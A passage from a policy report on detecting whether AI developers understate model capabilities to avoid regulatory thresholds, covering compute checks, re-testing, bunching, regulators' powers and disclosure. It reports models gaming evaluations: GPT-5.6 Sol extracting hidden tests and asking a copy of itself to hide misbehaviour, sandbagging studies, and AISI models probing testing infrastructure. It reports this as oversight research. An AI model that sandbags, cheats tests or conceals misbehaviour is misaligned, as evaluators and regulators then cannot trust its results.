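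The filter also covered skills that defenders need. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works without its original code, and security teams use it to analyse malicious software. In penetration testing, a company pays someone to attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses. A model that learned less about either will probably be less useful to defenders.

Although a list of excluded topics is good evidence of what Tencent did, it is weak evidence of what Hy4 can do, because a model may work out some attack techniques from its general knowledge of programming or from defensive texts that explain how a flaw arises. Press reports of the launch gave no scores comparing the model with and without the filter. Tencent (2026) promised system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety in its launch announcement, and it later published a safety evaluation card with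 the weights.

Outside researchers may be able to test the filter's effect themselves, because Tencent had already published the weights of an earlier version, described in *Hy4 Preview*. If Tencent trained that version without the filter, researchers could run both models on the same hacking and coding tests. Tencent says the final model is better at extended tasks and research, so a lower hacking score than the preview's would suggest that the filter worked.

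The draft export rules may again have been a motive. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, well below the proposed size limit, so its legal treatment could depend more on cyber ability than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. But Tencent launched Hy4 19 days after the draft, which left little time to filter the data and retrain a model of that size. Nobody has produced evidence that Tencent chose the filter because of the rules.

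### Why the cause matters most for open weights

Whether a model lacks an ability or refuses to use it matters less when the model is closed, as long as the refusals work. The developer can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and improve its filters after release. It gives up much of that control when it publishes the weights, because others can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further.

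Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. If a developer published a model that was good at hacking but refused to do it, the developer would be relying on every later user to leave the refusals in place.

Removing the ability protects better because it affects every copy of the model. Further training could still restore the ability, and how easily depends partly on how much the model already knows. Moonshot filtered the later stages of training, but K3.1 Pro probably shares a base with K3, and that base may already have learned a good deal about software flaws. Tencent published fine-tuning resources alongside Hy4's weights, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). They help with ordinary adaptation,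 such as teaching the model a company's terminology, but they also make it more important to know whether fine-tuning can restore the removed skills.

An ability that testing fails to elicit is worse for the public than for the developer. The developer may honestly report a low score and publish the weights, which it can't recall, then learn months later that someone has brought out the ability by building better software around the model.

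### Safer model or hidden ability?

A danger threshold should arguably lead developers to release reduced models, since it exists to keep harmful abilities out of circulation. Heim and Koessler made a similar point about developers who stay below a compute threshold. Customers still get most of what they wanted, such as help with ordinary programming. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material balanced cost and effectiveness well, though no method could eliminate the risk entirely.

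Sceptics can reply that outsiders would struggle to tell an honest reduction from a concealed ability. A developer could test its model with weak tools, then cite the low score as evidence that it had removed the ability. It could also exaggerate the earlier version's score to make a small reduction look larger. Outsiders cannot check the change without access to the earlier version.

The objection is a stronger reason to doubt developers' accounts of what they did than to doubt that an open model is safe. Outsiders can test an open model's published weights with good tools, then train the model further and test it again. If it still can't carry out serious attacks, how the developer reduced its cyber ability matters much less. For a closed model such as Opus 4.7, outsiders depend on the developer for evidence about both what it did and whether the model is safe.

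The earlier version also matters because the developer may still have it. Moonshot trained a model that scored 90.5%, and its promise about open weights doesn't prevent it from using that model or selling access to it. Moonshot disclosed the score, but a developer that reported only the weaker model's score would leave regulators unaware of the stronger model.

### What a credible claim of reduction would include

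Moonshot published the model's score with and without the reduction, which is the most useful single piece of evidence. A developer should give both scores on several tests, including at least one that outsiders can run. It should also report results for ordinary coding, since a drop in hacking alone suggests a targeted change, while a drop in both suggests a generally weaker model.

Readers can learn little from the scores unless they know how the developer elicited the model's abilities. The developer should state which tools the model had, how much time and how many attempts it got, and whether refusals counted as failures. It should also test both versions under the same generous conditions. If the reduced model had basic tools and the original had the best available, the difference in their scores would not show the effect of training.

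For open weights, the developer also needs to measure whether further training restores the ability. It could train the reduced model on relevant material and report how the score changes as it spends more. To use invented figures, if K3.1 Pro returned to 90% after $1,000 of training, the removal would barely delay an attacker. If it took $10 million, the removal would stop most criminals, though perhaps not a government. The developer can publish the costs and scores without publishing the method.

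Someone outside the company then has to repeat its tests on both the reduced and unreduced versions. Publishing the unreduced weights would release the ability the developer had removed, but the developer could give a government institute or a security firm supervised access to both models. The American and British testers had already evaluated K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so comparing K3.1 Pro with its unfiltered version would mostly have required Moonshot to give them a second model.

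## How an understated release could be detected

Supervised access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and its unfiltered twin would let outsiders check Moonshot's claim because Moonshot announced what it had changed. A developer that understates a model makes no such announcement, so outsiders have to notice something that doesn't fit, such as a compute figure too small for the hardware or a test score that other people easily beat with the same model. They can look for these discrepancies in five ways.

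| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate size and training compute | Published figures that contradict each other | False figures that agree; most closed models | Anyone, for open weights; regulators with access to records |
| Test the model again | An ability the developer did not report | Why the developer's score was lower | Anyone with good enough access |
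| Compare the developer's statements | Contradictions between audiences or dates | A false claim that never changes | Journalists and investors; regulators for confidential filings |
| Look for bunching | That some developers respond to a threshold | Which ones, and whether any of them lied | Anyone with data on many models |
| Use legal or contractual access | What the developer knew | Records that nobody requests or keeps | Authorities, hired evaluators, employees |

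Only the last check is likely to reveal what the developer knew. The others mostly tell an investigator where to look.

### Recalculating size and compute

DeepSeek-V3 passed this kind of check, since its published token count and chip-hours agreed.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. In a technical talk, one of its engineers mentions that the training took 20 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At their peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, those chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^25 operations, so the reported total would mean they ran at 13% of their peak. Large training runs usually reach a third or more. At 35%, the total would be 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The developer might have a good explanation, such as hours spent on failed experiments, which the European Commission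 lets it leave out, but the mismatch would give the Commission a reason to ask for one.

This check is of little use for the leading closed models. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for those released in 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An outsider could guess a closed model's active parameters from its price and speed, and its training data from what similar developers have used. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of four. With an estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could then be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, which is above the European threshold but could be on either side of California's. This method would not detect a developer that understated its total by 20% to get under a threshold.

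A cloud company's invoices are better records because they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can't easily alter them. A developer that trains in its own data centre has only its own logs. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups argued in a November 2026 letter to EU leaders that the heaviest duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the figures for compute.

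### Testing the model again

A tester can also measure what the model does without considering how the developer built it. If an outside team gets a much higher score than the developer reported, the model can do more than the developer's results suggested, whatever the reason. The 2025 review of rule-outs found several gaps of this kind. A matching score is weaker evidence that the developer reported the model's full ability, since both teams may have failed to bring out the same ability.

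Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a developer who treats a low score as proof of safety assumes its testers came close to the model's best performance. They would make developers state and justify that assumption, and submit the justification to outside experts. They think a developer might be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people if testers have more access than users do, such as a version without safety training and permission to train the model further. For harm that a model might cause on its own, they see no way to justify it yet, because testers would have to find the limit of the model's ability and not just outdo a human attacker. They want regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate, a much harsher consequence than SB 53's fines.

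A gap between two scores can also come entirely from the scoring method, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

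Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

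| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest result is about 24 times the lowest, although every method uses the same attempts by the same model. Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures can make it look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the remaining results fit anything from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

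METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared. This judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the developer's own scores, which an independent test is supposed to check.

Before drawing any conclusion from a gap between a developer's result and an outside tester's, a reader needs to know how each team ran the test and how it scored cheating. If OpenAI had reported 11.3 hours and an outside tester had then announced 270, many readers would have wrongly suspected understatement. Ideally, both teams would also publish records of the attempts so that others could score them again.

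### Tests the maker did not choose

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions only while it ran. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on public roads. They did not need to suspect that such software existed to show that the official figures were unreliable.

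An AI tester can do something similar by writing new tasks, keeping them private and making the setting look like ordinary use. A developer can't easily prepare a model to fail unseen tasks. But this works less well against a model that recognises tests in general, and METR noticed that Sol reasoned about its test environment.

In 2024, researchers showed that leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could be made to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their performance on harmless ones (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, *AI Sandbagging*, 2025). They also trained models to hide particular abilities and to aim for a chosen score, but had only mediocre success in making one imitate a weaker model's answers. The study did not show that any developer had used selective underperformance.

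*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a later experiment on whether testers would notice a model underperforming on purpose. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two small teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three were honest. To confuse the testers, the team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

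In the first phase, the testers had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't underperforming. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the underperforming model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, which was worse than guessing.

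Training was much better at restoring performance. Training on a single correct answer to a test question returned both underperforming models to full performance. Models that were not underperforming sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that anyone had hidden a capability.

That may not matter to a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The regulator can train the model a little and use the higher score, without deciding whether the lower one was deliberate. But it does matter to anyone who wants to accuse a developer of dishonesty, because all three accusations were false.

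The experiment was small, with one team of testers, two underperforming models built from the same open-weight model, and questions with clear answers. Because one team deliberately trained the models to underperform, the set-up is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a model holding back unprompted. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may not work as well against models that do this unprompted.

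In 2026, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex, a commercial model, sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches such crude attempts would probably catch worse ones. It would be more worried if future models looked much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't settle this in a normal pre-release evaluation, since they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. None of this evidence measures how often testers would catch a model that was holding back.

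### Comparing what a developer tells different readers

A developer that has a reason to understate a model's capabilities to regulators still has to persuade customers and investors that the model is strong. For example, a company might write in a share prospectus that its new model is among the five best in the world, then tell China's Commerce Ministry that the model isn't in the global top ten. One of the statements may be false, or the company may have used different rankings. In either case, the ministry could ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

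The comparison has to cover the same version of the model and the same ability. At the full launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI claimed the model came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index of general intelligence. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. Those statements don't conflict, because a model can be very good at general work and still fail to break into well-defended systems without help. The gap between OpenAI's July statement about how often Sol overstepped and its later test results is a stronger candidate for a conflict, though the tests were different.

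Comparing a developer's statements from different dates can be more useful than comparing its statements to different readers. System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessor, so a developer often measures the same model twice. If the older model's score rises sharply in the newer card, the developer has either improved its testing or reported too little the first time. Readers need copies of the original documents to make this comparison. People could argue about the sentence OpenAI deleted from its GPT-4.5 card only because someone had kept the first version.

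Claims in investor documents such as a prospectus are more credible than those in a launch post, because a company can face legal action for misleading the people who buy its shares. However, private companies show most of these documents only to investors, and listed groups such as Alphabet and Tencent rarely describe the training of a single model in their accounts. Journalists can compare a company's advertisements with its system cards, but regulatory filings are often confidential, in which case only the regulator can compare them with the advertisements. That comparison takes little time because the advertisements are already on the company's website.

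In the cases from 2025 and 2026, no investor document or filing appears to have surfaced that contradicts the developer's public statements. This is weak evidence of honesty because so few of the documents are available.

The last comparison is between the developer's claims and what users find. Thousands of people will try things that no tester thought of, and some will publish the results. These results come after release, when a developer can still restrict a closed model but cannot recall open weights. They may also depend on tools or training that users added. If a user gets a model to do something its developer had ruled out, that shows the developer's claim was too confident, but not that the developer knew about the capability.

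### Looking for bunching

The best-known study of bunching at a legal threshold is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. The study found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern that no ordinary business reason would explain.

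The pattern alone doesn't show what the firms did. Some stopped hiring, which is legal and resembles threshold design, while others may have had 52 employees and reported 49. To separate the two responses, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues needed a second source of data. They later compared the firms' own reports with payroll records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the excess.

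The same test could be applied to China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters. Suppose that 20 large models come out in the year after the rule takes effect. From the sizes of earlier models, a researcher expects two of the 20 to fall just below the limit, between 1.8 and 2 trillion, even if no developer cares about the rule. She finds six. With the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of uncommon events, the chance of finding six or more is

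1 − e^−2 × (1 + 2 + 2^2/2! + 2^3/3! + 2^4/4! + 2^5/5!) ≈ 1.7%

That would be fairly strong evidence that some developers were responding to the limit. If she had found four, double the expected number, the chance would have been about 14%, and nobody should draw a conclusion from that. (Treating the models as exactly 20 independent cases gives slightly lower figures, 1.1% and 13%.)

With so few releases, the test would also often miss real avoidance. If four of the 20 developers shrank their models to get under the limit, the other 16 would add an average of 1.6 models to the same range. The total would reach the six needed for a conclusive result a little less than half the time.

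She could also fool herself by checking several thresholds. If she checked six, with the same 1.7% chance of a false alarm at each, she would have about a 10% chance of at least one. To avoid this, she should choose the threshold and the range before looking at the data.

Round numbers complicate the test further, because engineers and marketing departments might choose 2 trillion anyway. A laboratory might aim for "a 2T model" and end up at 1.97 trillion because of how many experts and layers fit its chips, and another might round 2.04 trillion down in its announcement. A researcher could therefore check whether models also cluster just below 1 trillion or 3 trillion, where no rule applies, and compare releases before and after the October 2026 proposal. A cluster that appeared only below 2 trillion, and only after the proposal, would be much more convincing, especially if releases just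 above the limit disappeared at the same time.

The early releases show no such pattern. Developers had probably fixed most of their designs before the proposal, so the first models that could show a response would come out in 2027.

Bunching would be harder to study for training compute, because the European Commission's 30% margin makes any cluster near 10^25 FLOP harder to see and developers report their figures to the Commission, not to the public. The AI Office is therefore best placed to test for it.

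Even a perfect result would show only that developers respond to the threshold, not that any of them made a false statement. For closed models, finding out whether a developer designed the model to stay below the threshold or understated its capabilities requires access to the company's records.

### What officials could demand in late 2026

In late 2026, the EU's AI Office had stronger powers to inspect a model than its British and American counterparts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it demands from the developer is insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or other means, including its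 source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft allowed the Commission to ask for the model's weights and the computers that host it, among other things. Access to weights would matter a great deal for detecting sandbagging, because the only method that reliably restored performance in Taylor and colleagues' experiment required training the models.

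The Office has used its powers cautiously so far. Lawyers disagree about whether the information requests it sent in August are legally binding. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as binding, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may decline a simple request but can be fined for answering with false information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, also reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the Office must have at least a working list of those developers.

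By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders were still urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, which suggests that the Commission had not announced any.

Britain's AISI cannot compel developers to submit models for testing, so it relies on their consent. Its testing has worked well. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by its American counterpart, CAISI. But a voluntary arrangement can change quickly. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in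 September the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five major US developers had agreed to take part, but the agreements were voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

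In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If CAISI found that a model was much stronger than its developer had claimed, officials might act on the finding, but customers and other researchers might never hear about it. The halt was evidently not total, since results from American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out later. But outsiders most need CAISI's results for closed American models.

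By November, the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House staff had asked the center to report to them informally. Critics feared this would let politics affect its findings, while others thought it might bring the center more influence and money.

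| Body | What it could demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, model access and source code, with fines for refusal | Few staff; no evaluation announced |
| UK AISI | Nothing by law; access by agreement | Developers, or the US government, can restrict access |
| US CAISI, since renamed | Nothing by law; access by agreement | Small budget; officials halted publication |
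| Private evaluators | Whatever their contracts allow | The developer can end the arrangement |

### Evaluators who need permission

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that private evaluators can get extensive access to a model but have little control over the terms. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without its usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review its report before publication. METR had accepted the same kind of review for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

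METR says the review was meant to protect secrets and did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and the information most likely to expose an understatement, such as an unpublished score, is private. METR itself warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust oversight.

Evaluators also have a reason to avoid conflict with developers. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*), so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who publicly accused a developer of hiding a model's abilities might lose access to its next model. Chan did not claim that anyone had softened a finding for this reason, and METR's willingness to write about Sol's cheating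 is some evidence that evaluators will publish unfavourable findings.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Several teams may share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out long tests with many attempts. These conditions produce low scores, so a developer could arrange an honest but weak outside test by limiting the testers' time.

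Good tests have also become expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, up to two-fifths of CAISI's annual budget.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company over a long period, would avoid some of these problems. The evaluator could see scores from unreleased versions, watch staff choose which results to publish, and notice if the version sent to outside testers differed from the one customers would get. An outside auditor could do part of this job by checking a developer's compute records against its report to the AI Office. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the use of independent evaluators, but, as the Associated Press points out, their companies can limit the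 evaluators' access or stop using them. To be independent, an evaluator would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw and permission to publish without its approval.

### People inside the company

Employees already have access to the chip-hours and the unpublished scores, and they may also have seen a message explaining why the company left a figure out. That message could document a motive that outsiders could otherwise only infer.

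The EU's whistleblower tool is open to engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can submit a report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about its developer. These companies might be the first to notice that a model is more capable than its documentation suggests, but they have little reason to complain about the extra capability.

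An insider can be wrong, or may have seen only part of the evidence. An engineer who knows about a high score might not know that the company discarded it because the model had cheated, as Sol did in METR's tests. A tip therefore works best as the start of an investigation, when the AI Office can use it to decide which test result or chip log to request.

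## What the cases share, and what they mean for public capability claims

No employee, regulator or outside tester has shown that a developer in any of the six cases knowingly understated a model's capabilities to stay below a threshold. Developers did choose wording that suited them, read their own rules narrowly and publish less than critics wanted. The table grades the evidence for each step of the accusation.

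| Case | Type of threshold | Who measures | Developer's response | Grade of evidence | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voluntary promises about "frontier" models | Developer | Labels; a missing system card and a late one | Documented: labels and gaps. Possible: a wish to avoid the promises | OpenAI meant performance, not size; Google planned its card for full launch |
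| DeepSeek-V3 and the EU line | Training compute | Developer, with Commission powers to check | A narrow cost figure | Documented: the figure and what it left out. Inferred: that it misled people. Possible: a regulatory motive | DeepSeek wanted to look efficient and stated the main exclusions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Danger levels in a company framework that state law makes binding | Developer | A cautious cyber rating, but a lenient view of autonomy | Documented: missing safeguards. Inferred: a breach. Possible: a convenient judgement | A badly drafted sentence and an honest opinion |
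| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Export controls on named models, with no number | US government | OpenAI stressed Sol's defensive uses, then rated Astra Critical | Documented: both statements. Possible: understatement of Sol | Sol was the best model OpenAI had ready |
| China's draft catalogue | Compute, size or global rank | Exporter, with outside rankings | Two companies reportedly registered; none visibly shrank a model | Possible: avoidance in later designs | Small models are cheaper to run |
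| Opus 4.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 | Dangerous cyber ability | Developer; outsiders can test open weights | Training meant to reduce the ability | Documented: the announcements. Possible: an exaggerated reduction | The developers wanted safer models |

### Words, design and rivals

A developer can meet some of these thresholds by its choice of words. OpenAI decided what "frontier" meant, and later decided what its own framework required of a model rated High. Changing a definition takes almost no effort and does not affect the model's capabilities.

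To stay under a compute or parameter threshold, a developer usually has to change the model itself, by training it for less time or building in fewer experts, and may lose some performance. The counting rules still leave some room for argument, for example about whether discarded synthetic data belongs in the total. Reducing a model's hacking ability is also a design change, although the developer's description of it may be wrong.

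Other thresholds depend on how capable competing models are. A model can drop out of China's top ten while its developer does nothing, and a company that contests its EU classification compares its model with the most advanced ones. Moonshot's promise not to advance the frontier of cyber ability also depends on what other models can do. A developer that wants to stay under such a threshold can sometimes just wait for rivals to release better models.

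The known cases probably overrepresent understatement through wording, because anyone can read a system card, while a false compute figure in a confidential filing would leave no public trace.

### Why silence is hard to read

Economists have argued that sellers will disclose the quality of their products even when no law requires it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can report or conceal each fact but can't lie, perhaps because buyers can check or because the law punishes false advertising. Buyers know he has the facts and assume anything he leaves out is bad, so his best response is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

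Suppose ten developers each have a model with a different strength from 1 to 10, and buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average, 5.5. The developers of models 6 to 10 can get a higher price by proving their models' strength, so they do. Buyers now know that any undisclosed model is between 1 and 5 and pay 3, which leads the developers of models 4 and 5 to disclose too. The process continues until only the developer of the weakest model hasn't disclosed, and buyers can infer that its strength is 1.

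A regulatory threshold can make it unprofitable for developers to disclose the strength of their strongest models. Suppose ten models have strengths from 1 to 10, and buyers pay a price equal to a model's strength if it is published. A regulator then imposes a duty, costing the developer 8, on any model with a published strength of 8 or more. The developer of model 10 would keep only 2 after disclosing, so it stays silent, as do the developers of models 8 and 9. Buyers can't tell these three models from the five weakest, so they pay 5.25 for each, the average strength of all eight. The developers of models 1 to 5 therefore gain by staying silent too, and only those of models 6 and 7 gain by disclosing. A buyer who took silence as a sign of weakness would be wrong about three of the eight undisclosed models.

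The result depends heavily on how much the duty costs. If it cost 3 instead of 8, the developer of model 10 would keep 7 after disclosing, and the original argument would again hold for every model down to the weakest. This fits developers' behaviour so far. The duties in the EU and California cost little compared with a leading model's sales, and developers still boast about capability. The US licence requirement of June 2026 was closer to the high-cost case, since it took two models off the market.

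A second audience can change disclosure in other ways. *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment* (Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2011) models managers who know more than investors about their firm's opportunities, and whose investment decisions are influenced by the market for corporate control. In the model, managers with a long-term stake in the firm disclose only extremely good and extremely bad news. They withhold everything in between, whereas in the invented example the extremes are withheld. To interpret silence, an outsider therefore has to know what each audience would do with the information.

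AI releases also fit the original assumptions badly. Buyers can't verify a closed model's training compute, and they don't know which tests a developer ran but left out. Milgrom considered a version in which buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A launch post that gives scores for eight of the dozens of benchmarks a company has run looks a lot like this.

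### How far to discount a "below" report

A reader who can't check a developer's report can still estimate how often such reports are wrong. The estimate depends on the share of models that exceed the threshold and the share of those that developers report as below it. Nobody knows either share, so the figures here are invented.

Take 1,000 models, of which 30%, or 300, truly exceed a threshold. Developers report 40% of those, or 120, as below it, whether from dishonesty or weak testing. They also truthfully report the other 700 models as below. That makes 820 "below" reports, of which 120 are wrong:

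120 / (120 + 700) ≈ 15%

The rate is well under 40% because most reports come from models that really are below the threshold. Without any report, the chance that a given model exceeds the threshold is 30%. The report is still useful because it cuts that chance by half.

If outside testers catch 60% of the false reports, they remove 72 and leave 48. About 6% of the remaining reports are then false (48 / (48 + 700)). This assumes the testers never accuse an honest developer. If they also wrongly flagged 10% of the 700 honest reports, they would accuse 70 honest developers along with the 72 they caught correctly, and about half their accusations would be false. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the testers wrongly flagged all three honest models.

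The share of "below" reports that are wrong depends heavily on how many models exceed the threshold. If only 10% did, about 4% of "below" reports would be wrong. If 60% did, which could be true of the leading companies' newest models, 37.5% would be wrong. A "below" report from a leading company therefore deserves more checking than one from a small developer, even if the two are equally honest.

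### Errors in the other direction

Other pressures push claims upward, so readers can't assume that every model is stronger than its developer says. Marketing departments pick the best results. Test questions can also leak into the training data (contamination). If a model can solve 60% of the tasks on a test and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

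Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. NIST attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn an unintended solution because it earns a high reward.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. In the institute's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the answer or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the solution. When a set-up error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure,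 which set off a security alert.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. The risk of inflated results is greater for testers who don't have time for this review. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A fixed discount for cheating wouldn't work either, because cheating rates vary so much between models. The security company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so even a separate discount for each developer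 would be wrong. These rates also don't measure how inflated a score is, because an attempt to cheat raises the score only if it succeeds and the tester misses it.

AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tries to cheat. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make the inflation harder to find.

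Whether a published figure is more likely to be too high or too low depends on what it measures. Given developers' commercial incentives, scores for general ability are more likely to be too high, and figures for cost and compute too low. Hacking scores could be wrong in either direction. A developer may want a low score for the regulator and a high one for security customers. The model may also have cheated on the test, which would raise its score, or been given poor tools, which would lower it.

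### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information that a company made public about its flagship model or its own practices. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. The fall partly reflects a harder test, with 55 new indicators, and a different list of companies. This third edition appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting its results in October 2026.

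| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Results of risk tests at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Companies published information that helps sell their models but very little that would let outsiders check them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies share less about risks because the results could expose them to lawsuits. Only IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed their training compute. The developers thought to use the most compute were the least open about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators.

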